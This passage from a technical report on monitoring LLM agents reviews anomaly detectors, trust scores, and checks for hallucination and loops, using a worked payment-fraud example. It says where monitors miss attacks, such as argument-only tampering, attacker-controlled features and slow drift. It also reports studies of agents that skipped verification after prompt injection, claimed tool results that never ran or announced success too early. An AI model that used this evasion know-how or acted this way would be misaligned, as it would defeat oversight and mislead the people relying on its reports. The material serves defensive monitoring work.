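The structure greatly improved recall, and the two larger models lost little precision. But about half of the test runs were abnormal, which makes precision look better than it would in ordinary use. Judging from DeepSeek-V3's figures, the system flagged about 7% of normal runs, more than the new-account feature did in the example above.

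In another test, a technology company's own security testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system caught 132 of the 140 runs (94.3%) in which the testers had disrupted the order of the agent's steps. In one kind of attack, text hidden in a file led the agent to write its report before it had verified the code. This agent follows five fixed stages, so a change of order stands out. Such a change would probably be harder to detect in an accounts agent that handles varied requests.

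### Comparing whole runs with groups of normal runs

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes each run more fully, as a graph in which each step is a point and links show which steps came next, used earlier data or delegated work. Two neural networks convert the graph into a list of numbers. One processes the attributes of the steps, such as the tool and whether the call succeeded, and the other processes the shape of the graph.

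The networks learn only from normal runs. For each run, the software makes a harmless variation, perhaps by swapping two independent look-ups, and several versions that each break one regularity. For example, an agent might act outside its role, data might come from an unexpected source, a hand-off might be missing or a loop might run too long. Training moves the harmless variation closer to the original and the broken versions further away.

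The system then sorts the normal runs into 150 groups. If *v* is the list of numbers for a new run and *c*ₖ is the centre of group *k*, the suspicion score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

*S* = minₖ ‖*v* − *c*ₖ‖²

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than 1% of normal training runs exceed it. In the main test, the system caught 89.4% of 808 abnormal runs and flagged 5 of 562 normal ones, a false-positive rate of 0.89%. With so few false alarms, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2%. When they replaced the 150 groups with a single description of normal behaviour, recall fell by about a third. The accounts agent's audits and weekly payments cause the same problem for a single mean.

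The design of the test makes these results hard to apply to a real company. The normal runs came from household, science and shopping tasks in one dataset, while the abnormal runs came from three others, so the system may have learned partly to tell the datasets apart. It caught all 200 runs with ordinary failures, including hallucinations, although the graph records categories, not the text of the agent's statements. That would be surprising if the normal and failed runs were otherwise alike. On the broadest of the three collections, recall was 82.7%, with weaker results for instructions hidden in outside text.

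Speed should be less of a concern. The system can rescore a run after every step, and rescoring took about 0.1 seconds on average at the slowest points.

### Reading what the calls contain

The furniture supplier fraud can change a single tool-call argument and leave the rest of the run looking normal. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse a detector performs if it ignores the content of tool calls. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The detectors learned from labelled examples of both, unlike a baseline fitted on normal runs.

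One detector used only the tool's name, the length of the response and a numeric code computed from the arguments of each call. Another used numerical representations of the meaning of the arguments and responses. Zavrak compared them by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the detector reads | New tasks in the test | Same tasks in training and test |
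|---|---:|---:|
| Basic facts about each call | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content of arguments and responses | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The gap between the columns exists because each task uses its own set of tools. A detector that has seen a task in training can recognise the task instead of the attack. A company that tests a baseline on a random selection of past runs may get a similarly inflated result.

The best detector scored 0.975 on new tasks without using a graph. It averaged and pooled the content of all calls and fed the result to a standard statistical classifier. On this dataset, the content of the calls mattered far more than the links between them. But all the attacks targeted one agent model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may also have learned to recognise that model's writing style.

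In one test, a content-based detector caught only 36.8% of the 57 sessions in which an attack altered just the arguments, compared with 86.9% of those in which both the arguments and the responses had changed. The payment fraud would probably fall into the harder group, because swapping one account number for another barely changes the meaning of a call. Comparing the account number directly with the supplier's file is still the better check.

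### Unfamiliar tools and rare attacks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested simple detectors under conditions closer to a company's. The detectors used ten behavioural features, including run length, tool variety, immediate repeats and the share of calls that appear to change something. They learned from synthetic runs of email, banking, web, coding and medical agents, again with labelled attacks. The precision figures below assume that 2% of sessions are attacked, and the last column shows the results when Abbasi and colleagues hid every tool's identity.

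| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate per run | Precision | False-positive rate, all tools unfamiliar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Behavioural features | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 28.4% |
| Behavioural features and tool counts | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 65.7% |
| Behavioural features and order of tools | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 73.7% |

Even with familiar tools, the best of these detectors would raise about three false alerts for every correct one, partly because 27% of the harmless test runs were written to look suspicious. The second detector's precision rose from 7.6% to 11.7% when the harmless runs included only ordinary ones.

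The last column suggests that if the company gives the accounts agent a new set of payment tools, a detector that relies on tool names may start flagging most harmless sessions. The false-positive rate jumped because the training data for these detectors included no unknown tools. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly hid some tool names during training, the false-positive rate of the detector that uses the order of tools stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%.

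Adjusting the threshold was a weaker remedy. Doing so with 200 unlabelled runs from an unfamiliar field of work restored the usual number of alerts, but recall then fell to between 12% and 27% in the detector that reads the order of tools. That detector was still bad at ranking attacked sessions above harmless ones.

The detectors had also learned some superficial patterns. Much of the signal in the behavioural features came from a property of the outside text that its writer controls. When Abbasi and colleagues changed that property, the second detector's recall fell from 77.1% to 3.3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still work on an agent, but a builder should still check whether an outsider can set the value of each feature.

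### Google's layered detector

A baseline that flags many harmless sessions can still be useful for selecting sessions for a more careful check. In September 2026, Google offered a private preview of a service called Agent Anomaly Detection, which works in this way. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

| Layer | What it examines | What it does |
|---|---|---|
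| 1. Statistical and small machine-learning models | All sessions | Selects unusual ones |
| 2. A language model | The selected sessions in full | Gives a verdict and an explanation |
| 3. Analysis of individual tool calls | Cases that need closer examination | Checks executions, states and the history of parameters |

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example in which a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or openly breaks a policy. The first layer selects the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The second analyses the exchange and classifies it as systematic scraping of the catalogue. The service reports a critical finding with a stated probability of 95% and recommends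 limiting or blocking the tool for that user.

The 95% is the system's confidence in this one finding, not its rate of correct alerts. Neither Google Cloud's overview nor Help Net Security's article gives a false-positive rate or a recall figure. The example also resembles the year-end audit, since an employee might have a good reason to retrieve a whole catalogue. Whether the second layer could tell legitimate retrieval from misuse would depend on what information it had about the employee's duties.

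Google first presented the service at its Cloud Next 26 conference, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* described it as identifying unusual behaviour in real time. According to the current documentation, though, the service reads copies of the logs in "near real-time" while the agent keeps working, so it adds no delay but cannot stop the call it is examining. A developer can write code that fetches the findings and blocks later calls if the severity and probability are high enough. This could interrupt the inventory scraping halfway through the catalogue, but it might come too late for a fraud that needs only one payment.

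The service's listed categories are tool misuse, abuse of identity or privileges, cascading failures, rogue agents and resource exhaustion. Goal hijack, the first entry in OWASP's Top 10, has no category of its own, although Google includes indirect prompt injection under tool misuse. According to Help Net Security, Google is also developing a way for customers to define their own anomalies in ordinary language and written rules, and to test them on past traffic. A customer with an accounts agent might be able to use this to add new bank accounts as a feature.

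### How two stages change the error rates

A second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover a session that the first stage passed. Suppose the first stage selects 90% of harmful sessions and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage confirms 90% of the harmful sessions it receives but only 10% of the harmless ones. The combined rates are:

Recall = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

False-positive rate = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

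The system raises a tenth as many false alarms as the first stage alone, but misses 19% of harmful sessions instead of 10%. Anthropic's two-stage classifier for Claude Code showed the same trade-off, with far fewer wrong blocks and more misses.

The first stage should therefore have a low threshold and use a wide range of features. If it measured only volume and repetition, it would never pass the four-call payment fraud to the language model in the second stage. If it also selected sessions with new account numbers, it would pass on the fraud along with every payment to a new supplier.

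### Snowflake's detector and the value of context

In October 2026 Snowflake, a cloud data company, described its own two-stage system, Dangerous Agent Activity Detection. A cheap model screens each trace, and a more capable reasoning model examines the ones it flags. Neither stage is a statistical baseline. The second model also receives context about the organisation, such as the user's role and authority.

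The published results come from Snowflake's tests on its own staff. In a three-week trial, the system analysed about 6,000 sessions by employees who test security by attacking systems. At first it found potentially risky activity by all of them, but it raised no alerts once it took into account what they had permission to test. In a separate trial, it analysed about 12,000 traces from engineers doing ordinary work and flagged three people. In one case, an agent had caused a real problem by shutting down a process for all users of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing software development that resembled a search for machines on a network.

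These trials mainly support using context to reduce false alarms. In the first trial, Snowflake treated all the testers' activity as authorised, so there were no confirmed attacks and the trial could not measure recall. In the second, one of the three flagged people was flagged correctly, but Snowflake does not state how many engineers took part, so the false-positive rate per person is unknown. Three other models checked every trace for misses, and people reviewed the cases where those models gave different results. A harmful run that all three models classified as harmless would have gone unnoticed.

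Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal traces a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or about 36 at most. This rate counts both correct and false alerts, so it reflects how much reviewers have to check, not how accurate the system is.

Context would easily show that the accounts agent's audit was legitimate, because the monitor could check that a finance manager had requested it. But roles and permissions would not expose the furniture supplier fraud, which uses only permitted tools. To detect the fraud, the second model would still need a record of whether anyone had approved the new account number.

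### Baselines that include manipulated runs

A company that fits its baseline to past sessions may unknowingly include some in which the agent was already hijacked. Suppose it starts with 100 normal sessions, with a mean of 4 calls and a standard deviation of 2, and adds 12 sessions in which the agent copied records with 40 calls each. The mean rises to 7.9 and the standard deviation to 11.3. Another session of 40 calls now scores (40 − 7.9) / 11.3, or 2.8, so it no longer triggers an alert with a threshold of 3.

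One common remedy is to use the median instead of the mean, and the median distance from it instead of the standard deviation. A few extreme sessions barely affect either median. This helps with the bulk copying but not with a fraudulent account that the company has already paid, because the monitor will treat that account as familiar.

A manipulated run can have a lasting effect on systems that learn sequences. In Liu and colleagues' design, new data can add relations between tools but never remove them, so a sequence from a manipulated run counts as normal until someone rebuilds the model. The company should therefore keep a list of the runs behind each baseline, so that it can refit the baseline without any run it later finds was manipulated.

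*AgentGuardian* (2026) can start with cleaner data because it learns an agent's normal sequences during a dedicated staging phase. It then restricts the agent to those sequences. An accounts team, for example, could run the agent for a few weeks on emails and invoices that people had already checked. The system would then block any legitimate work that did not occur in those weeks until it was updated, so the staging phase has to include rare tasks such as audits and refunds.

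### Agents with no history

A new agent has no past sessions to compare with. Google's service cannot enrol an agent until the agent has produced logs. Even a few dozen sessions may be too few for rare events. If the accounts agent paid no new accounts in its first 50 sessions, the standard deviation for that feature is 0, and calculating the z-score would mean dividing by zero. The builder has to choose a minimum standard deviation by judgement, and that choice determines how suspicious the first payment to a new account will look.

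A baseline learned from one agent may not work for another. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on one collection of agent runs and tested them on AgentDojo, which has different tools and tasks. None did better than chance, with areas under the ROC curve from 0.473 to 0.520. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. The two collections differ in many ways, so a baseline from a very similar agent in the same company might work better.

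The prompt for AlignmentCheck, Meta's guard that compares each action with the user's goal, did carry over to AgentDojo. Run with an open model, it scored 0.930 there without training on either collection, although Meta had previously used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt. A company deploying a new agent for its accounts could therefore start with a watchdog agent and written rules, then add a baseline once it has enough checked sessions. Until then, people could approve every payment to a new account.

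### Gradual change and refitting

The accounts agent's behaviour will also change for ordinary reasons, such as growth in the number of suppliers. Suppose its average rises by 10% a month, from 4 calls per session to about 12.6 after a year. An average session would then score 4.3 against the original baseline, which has a standard deviation of 2, and trigger a false alert. If the company refits the baseline every month, the same session scores only about 0.6 against the previous month's average of 11.4. However, a manipulation that changed the agent's behaviour slowly could then also avoid triggering an alert.

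The company can keep both and use the fixed baseline to detect long-term change. *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes several measures for comparing periods, including the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool calls into another. An extra tool call that makes a fraudulent edit before a payment counts as 1, the same as a harmless extra search, so this measure works better for trends over many runs than for single runs.

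*Agent Drift* also uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the agent uses each tool. If edits to supplier records used to make up 2% of calls, 200 recent calls should include about 4 edits and 196 other calls. Suppose they actually include 12 edits and 188 other calls:

χ² = (12 − 4)² / 4 + (188 − 196)² / 196 ≈ 16.3

If calls were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The result is therefore a reason to examine the twelve edits, even if no single session looked unusual. A system could also include it in the agent's trust score.

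A detected change may be harmless. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the servers that provide tools to agents, compares a baseline period with a recent one and has a language model score the change from 1 to 5. The prompt reserves high scores for behaviour that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects. Offering more tools or contacting a new domain is not enough on its own for a server to receive a high score.

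When the company refits the baseline, it needs to know whether the new one is better than the old one. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that compares prompts with a fixed set of reference examples, lets users mark each alert as correct or false and uses these marks to adapt the examples. Before the new set replaces the old one, the software runs both through the same test. This matters because users see only the alerts, so they can report false alarms but not misses, and repeated adjustments could make the monitor steadily more lenient. For the accounts agent, the test should include the copied supplier list, the payment to the fraudulent account and the year-end audit. The company should reject any new baseline that misses an attack the old one caught.

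## Stopping false information from spreading between steps and agents

Comparing an agent's behavior with a statistical baseline may not reveal an invented fact, because the agent can otherwise behave as usual. The accounts agent can search for an invoice, write a note and prepare a payment in the normal order while using an invoice number that doesn't exist. To stop what OWASP calls a cascading hallucination, a monitor has to check the statement itself, preferably before another step or agent relies on it.

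### One invented invoice number

Suppose the furniture supplier sends a payment reminder but leaves out the invoice number. The accounts agent searches the database, which returns two invoices from this supplier, INV-2041 and INV-2047. The agent then writes that the reminder concerns INV-2074. The model swapped two digits by mistake, with no attacker involved.

The agent saves a note in the supplier's file that INV-2074 is overdue. The next day, another run reads the note and enters INV-2074 as the reference for a payment, and the payment tool accepts it because the format is correct. A second agent, which approves payments, receives a message that INV-2074 is overdue. It searches for earlier payments with that reference, finds none and approves. But the correct invoice number is INV-2047, which the company paid last week, shortly before the reminder arrived, so it has now paid the same bill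 twice.

If the approving agent had asked for a copy of the invoice, the accounts agent would have looked up INV-2074 and found no record. It might then have repeated the search until it ran out of steps.

| Where the number appears | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's output | Does the number appear in an email or tool result from this run? | A real number that belongs to the wrong invoice |
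| The note in memory | Does the note have a source other than the agent's own words? | A source that is itself wrong |
| The payment's arguments | Does the database contain this invoice, and is it unpaid? | A different unpaid invoice from the same supplier |
| The message to the approving agent | Has anyone confirmed each claim in the message? | A claim that no available record covers |
| Repeated searches | Has the agent learned anything new? | An invented number that causes no repetition |

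### Comparing the output with the tool result

The earliest check is on the sentence where the number first appears. Software can extract every invoice number from the agent's output and search the run's emails and tool results for each one. INV-2074 appears in none of them, so the software can send the sentence back for correction before the agent saves anything.

Sometimes an agent reports a search that never ran, so there is no tool result to compare with its report. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied 13 older models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In one experiment, between 0% and 42.5% of traces, depending on the model, reported results although no tool call had run. This happened largely because the surrounding software accepted the final answer and skipped the tool call when a model wrote both in the same reply. Builders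 can prevent much of this by having the software reject any final answer that follows a tool call it has not run.

An agent can also report success too early. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a system that reviewed a test agent's log and found that the agent announced every reminder as set before the reminder service had confirmed it. The confirmations took 97 seconds on average. The proposed repair was to hold each success message until the confirmation arrived. The log contained only 12 synthetic events, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how well the system would detect it elsewhere. For the accounts agent, the equivalent rule would hold the message "payment sent" until the bank returned a receipt.

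### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

Gurram also tested a runtime monitor that withholds an answer if the agent has made at least two tool or format errors, or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. The monitor uses no language model and takes about 7 microseconds per trace.

In 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers. The share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%, according to a simple text-matching score. But withholding the same number of answers at random would also have removed about a third of the wrong ones:

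55.8% × (1 − 0.335) ≈ 37.1%

Only about 4 of the 23 percentage points therefore came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The rest came from giving fewer answers.

Even this small advantage disappeared under stricter scoring. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could recompute their correct results and check the agents' answers against them. The monitor withheld answers on 186 of the 475 tasks that allowed this check. In a separate run without the monitor, the agent answered 100 of those 186 tasks wrongly, while a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Some of the difference comes from variation between runs, but the result gives no reason to think that the monitor could recognise wrong answers. Gurram withdrew an earlier claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every tool-calling model.

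The number check did especially badly. Of the 62 answers it withheld, only 24% were wrong by the text-matching score, compared with 56% of all answers. It treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported numbers. A check for the accounts agent should therefore extract only invoice numbers, account numbers and amounts. It should also send the agent back to the database where possible, since a withheld answer leaves the employee's task unfinished.

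### Why a valid but wrong argument escapes

A format check tests whether an argument has the right type and shape. For an invoice number, this might mean the letters INV, a hyphen and four digits. INV-2074, INV-2041 and INV-2047 all pass. A tool that accepts any number in this format runs normally and returns no error for a monitor to count.

In Gurram's main experiment, the software changed one argument in the agent's first tool call to a wrong but valid value. If a user asked about the weather in London, for example, the tool might receive Manchester instead. The agent saw the result and could have repeated the call with the right city. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

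| Runs compared | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| 376 pairs in which the altered run had no format errors | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

The larger figure covers runs in which the wrong argument reached the tool and no call failed the format check. Agents rarely noticed the error and retried with the correct argument.

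The monitor didn't detect the wrong arguments either. Its error-counting rule fired on 3.2% of the 374 runs with a wrong but valid argument and 3.5% of the same tasks without the change, a difference of about one run. The rule counts failed calls, and a request for Manchester's weather succeeds even when Manchester is the wrong city.

The software has to compare the argument of a tool call with the user's request, or with a record that the request refers to. Comparing the answer with the tool result would miss the error if an agent was asked about London but looked up Manchester and reported its temperature accurately. Gurram found that checking the argument separated altered runs from unaltered ones, but warns that this was partly because of how the experiment created the errors.

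The accounts company can make an easier comparison. Before accepting a payment, its software can search the database for INV-2074 and reject the call if the invoice doesn't exist. If the agent had instead written INV-2041, a real invoice but the wrong one, the software would also have to compare the amount and purchase order.

### Predicting which questions lead to hallucinations

A monitor can also try to recognise when an agent is likely to invent something. *Towards Mitigation of Hallucination for LLM-empowered Agents* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watchdog called HalMit that learns which questions in an agent's field the agent tends to answer wrongly.

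Before deployment, HalMit uses several models to question the agent and another to judge each answer. It stores the questions that produced hallucinations, then makes new versions of them, some more specific and some about similar subjects, to find more of the agent's weak points. When an answer is correct, HalMit starts from a new random question. It uses reinforcement learning to select the kinds of variation most likely to make the agent uncertain.

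During use, HalMit compares the meaning of each new question with that of the stored questions, much as MELON compares tool calls. If the new question closely resembles a group of three stored questions that led to hallucinations, HalMit raises an alert. Otherwise, it measures how much the agent's answers to the new question vary in meaning across several attempts. It raises an alert if they vary more than the answers to the stored questions used for comparison.

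In the main test, agents based on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 answered questions on medical treatment, inheritance of disease, New York City and modern history. The test compared HalMit with three other methods by the area under the ROC curve, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What it uses | Range over eight tests | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Predictive probability | The probability the model gave to its own words | 0.48–0.74 | 0.61 |
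| Prompted judgement | A language model's opinion of the answer | 0.48–0.69 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Inconsistency between several answers | 0.70–0.86 | 0.78 |
| HalMit | Similar past questions and variation between answers | 0.70–0.90 | 0.83 |

HalMit therefore did somewhat better than SelfCheckGPT on average, and it also scored higher with four other models on the medical treatment questions. But all six models date from 2023 and 2024 and have only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The questions that mislead a current model may be quite different, so a company would have to repeat the exploration for its own agent and after each change of model.

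The test also scored hallucinations by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. A correct answer in different words could count as a hallucination, so the figures partly measure wording. The experiments covered question answering but not tool calls. HalMit might detect that the accounts agent often makes mistakes when a supplier omits the invoice number, and flag those cases for human review. It would not check whether INV-2074 exists, which a database lookup can establish with far more certainty.

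### Checking what the agent saves to memory

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes cascades of false information partly to systems that store and reuse unverified claims, which seem better supported as they are repeated. It recommends tracking where each claim came from and keeping unsupported claims out of memory.

For the accounts agent, the software could require every saved invoice number to point to a database result or an email, so it would refuse to save INV-2074 as a fact. If the agent needed to record a guess, the software could label it "unverified" and keep the label attached when other runs read the note. The payment tool would then reject any argument with that label.

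The label must depend on the original source, not on how many notes repeat the claim. The software should also record which notes and payments used each saved claim. When an employee discovers that INV-2074 doesn't exist, the company can correct every note and payment that used it.

### Checking messages between agents

Passing information through several agents can reduce hallucination. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 experiments in which models answered questions in sequence, each reading the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents removed unsupported material but also lost some correct information.

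Those agents were answering general knowledge questions, which a later model may be able to answer for itself. An approving agent has only the information about a company's invoices that it receives or looks up. It would be more likely to accept INV-2074 if the message from the accounts agent were its only source.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found much less correction when they planted a false statement in systems of cooperating agents. In five of the six systems tested, every agent eventually adopted it, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In two systems with a central coordinator, a false statement reached every agent when it began with the coordinator, but only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other when it began with an ordinary worker.

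They model the spread with the chance β that an agent adopts a false statement from one other agent in a round, and the chance δ that it later drops the statement. If agents adopt statements from different sources independently, an agent that reads the statement from *k* others adopts it with probability:

1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

With β = 0.5, one source gives a 50% chance of adoption and two give 75%. If *n* agents all read one another's messages, a rare false statement tends to spread at first when:

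β(*n* − 1) > δ

With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, an error would tend to die out among three agents, because 0.4 is less than 0.5, but spread among four, because 0.6 is more. The condition helps explain why adding agents can make errors harder to contain. It is of little use for a strict chain such as the accounts example, where an error can pass from one agent to the next without circulating. Xie and colleagues present the general version as a rough guide, not a calibrated prediction.

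The defence divides each message into separate claims and compares them with claims that the system has already confirmed. It releases supported claims and blocks contradicted ones. If a claim is neither supported nor contradicted, the software can attach a warning, verify it only if it comes from an influential agent, or verify every such claim. It verifies claims using a prepared collection of facts and a language model. When the software blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a correction. It limits retries to prevent an endless loop of corrections.

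The main comparison averages results over three systems and three ways of presenting the false statement:

| Defence | Final result free of the false statement | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| A guard judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim check, warning on unknown claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
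| Claim check, selective verification | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim check, full verification | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The guard that judged whole messages often kept the false statement out of the final result, but it also stopped the agents from finishing their work. Removing a single claim let the rest of the message through. Full verification used nearly twice as many tokens as selective verification and gave a small improvement.

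Detecting false statements without blocking them barely helped. When Xie and colleagues kept detection but removed the blocking step, only 3.1% of runs ended without the false statement, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

The results also depend on what the system can check. It can reject INV-2074 if its facts include a complete list of invoices. With only a few confirmed invoices, it cannot tell whether the number is false, and the version with the least overhead would pass it on with a warning. For payments, the software should therefore query the accounting database for every unknown invoice number. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

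### Restarting a conversation before it fails

A monitor can also look for signs that an agent is confused, without checking each claim. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) uses "rogue agent" to mean an agent whose mistakes can make the whole group fail, even if it has no harmful aim.

Their main test is a guessing game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and a second agent has descriptions of ten suspects. They exchange information until the first agent accuses a suspect, which ends the game. A false description from the second agent can lead to a wrong accusation.

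At each turn, the monitor examines the probabilities that the model gave to different words at the points where it named a suspect. One measure is entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the model gives one suspect a probability of 97% and another 3%, the entropy is about 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit if it gives each 50%. The monitor can use a classifier trained on 210 games to estimate the chance of success from the highest entropy in the turn, two other measures of how the probabilities are distributed, and the number of turns so far. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software restarts the game.

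With one restart allowed, the success rate rose by 6.1 percentage points with GPT-4o, 10.3 with Qwen-2.5-72B and 10.6 with Llama-3.1-70B. In a version where all agents had the same role, the gains were 4.1 to 7.0 points. The largest gain in the guessing game, 17.4 points, came from a harder setting with 14 suspects and two restarts.

Barbi and colleagues also tested a simulation in which agents share a limited stock of fish. With Qwen-1.5-110B, the share of games in which the stock survived rose from 35% to 55%. That is 11 games instead of 7 out of only 20, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

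Some of the improvement might come just from having a second attempt. Barbi and colleagues tested this by comparing monitors of different quality on Qwen-2.5-72B. With one restart, success rose from 59.8% to 70.1% with their chosen monitor but only to 62.0% with the worst one, although games were about equally long with both monitors. Choosing when to restart therefore seems to have mattered. Restarts made games longer, by a factor of about 1.6 with one restart in the main version and 1.9 with two.

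They then reviewed 50 cases in which the monitor had raised an alert with Llama-3.1-70B:

| Problem found | Share of the 50 alerts |
|---|---:|
| False information in a message | 48% |
| Repeated questions about the same suspect | 16% |
| An agent had lost track of its role | 8% |
| An agent failed to recall information it had received | 4% |
| No clear problem | 24% |

Thus 76% of the alerts had an identifiable cause, and the rest may have been false alarms. The review shows that the monitor often reacted to real confusion, but it can't show how many hallucinations the monitor missed.

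Restarting only the agent that triggered the alert did not help. The success rate was 56.6%, slightly below the 59.8% without intervention, probably because the old messages, including any false statements, remained in the conversation. Similarly, in the accounts example, restarting the agent but leaving its note in the supplier's file would leave INV-2074 ready for the next run. A restart is safe only if it removes the note and happens before the company sends the payment.

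An uncertainty monitor is probably most useful when the invoice number first appears. The next run only has to copy INV-2074 from the note, which a model can do with little uncertainty, so low entropy at that point would not be evidence that the invoice exists.

### Detecting loops and stalled progress

False information can also keep an agent working without making progress. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses the term "operational hallucination" for repeated actions that ignore what has already happened. Its rule marks a run as stuck after three identical tool calls in a row.

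The tests covered seven older models on four tasks, with at most ten turns per run. Under the direct instructions, the rule marked 9 of the 28 runs. Eight of these involved requests the agent should have refused. In the ninth, Llama-3.1 correctly calculated an average profit from a file, then kept rereading the file and repeating the calculation until it reached the limit.

This is evidence that loops occur even after an agent has the right answer, but it does not measure how accurately the rule finds them, because Yu and colleagues used the rule itself to define a loop. They also replayed recorded runs through a proposed supervisor and reported that it caught every failure without false alarms. That result does not apply to loops, because the replay covered cases in which an agent refused a harmful request and then acted on it anyway.

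*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three simple checks, which could work as follows for the accounts agent:

| Check | Raises an alert when | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | The run reaches 50 steps | Reacts late to a short loop and may stop a long audit |
| Repeated call | The agent searches for INV-2074 three times | Misses searches for "INV 2074" and "2074" |
| Lack of progress | Three steps produce no new information | May flag an agent that is waiting for the bank |

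For the repeated-call check, the software computes a short code from the tool's name and arguments. Identical calls have the same code. The guide's formula detects a loop when two matching calls, at steps *i* and *j*, occur close enough together:

code(*i*) = code(*j*) and 0 < *j* − *i* ≤ *W*

Here *W* is the largest allowed gap. With *W* = 5, identical searches at steps 4 and 7 would raise an alert. The written rule instead lets the builder choose how many repetitions trigger an alert. This would be safer for an accounts agent that has good reason to ask the bank twice whether a payment has cleared.

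A progress check needs a way to measure progress, so the accounts software could keep a list of facts the run has established, such as a matching purchase order or a confirmed amount. Three differently worded searches that all return "no record" would add one fact at most, so a progress check could catch a loop that the repeated-call check misses. In a related approach, the controller in *AgentLoop* (2026) checks what evidence is missing and whether another tool call or round of reasoning is likely to supply it.

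Builders can also look for possible loops before deployment. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, developed a program that examines an agent's code for model calls, tool calls or transfers between agents that can repeat without an effective limit. They applied it to 6,549 code repositories. Such a check could reveal that the accounts and approving agents can return a request to each other forever, but it cannot show whether a particular run is making progress.

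A monitor that detects a loop can start with a mild response. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that skips the repeated call and warns the agent after three identical calls. If the agent makes the same call again, the software pauses and asks the user what to do.

Some evidence suggests that a warning can work. *RADAgent* (2026) describes an agent for genetic analysis that often failed to recognise when it had finished. Its software detected repeated calls and sent the model a message to write a summary. The message appeared 14 times in six sessions and ended the loop in 12 cases, while the other two reached the call limit. This is a small sample from one kind of agent, and the success rate excludes any loops that the software failed to detect.

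If the accounts agent is told to summarise, it might write after several failed searches that it had checked INV-2074, and the approving agent could take this as confirmation. The software should instead send the last database result, "no record", with the request and block the payment until someone finds the correct invoice.

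## Computing trust scores and using them to limit agents

Checks on invoice numbers, repeated searches and tool calls each test one part of one run. If the accounts agent fails several of them in a month, the company may want to restrict it even though no single failure was serious. To act on such a pattern, the company can combine the results over time into a trust score, which OWASP recommends without giving a formula.

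### Watchdogs in wireless networks

Engineers used similar scores long before language models. In *Mitigating Routing Misbehavior in Mobile Ad Hoc Networks* (2000), Marti, Giuli and colleagues studied wireless networks without base stations, in which each device forwards data for the others. Some devices agree to forward data but then drop it because they are overloaded, faulty, selfish or malicious.

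The design separates detection from scoring. After a device sends a data packet to its neighbour, a program called the watchdog listens for the neighbour to send the packet on. If it hears nothing within a set time, it counts a failure. When the number of failures passes a threshold, it reports the neighbour.

A second program, the pathrater, keeps a rating for every known device. A device starts at 0.5, gains 0.01 every 200 milliseconds while it is on a route in use (up to 0.8), and loses 0.05 when a link breaks. If the watchdog reports a device, that device's rating drops to −100. The pathrater averages the ratings along each possible route and picks the route with the highest average, so it avoids a reported device whenever another route exists.

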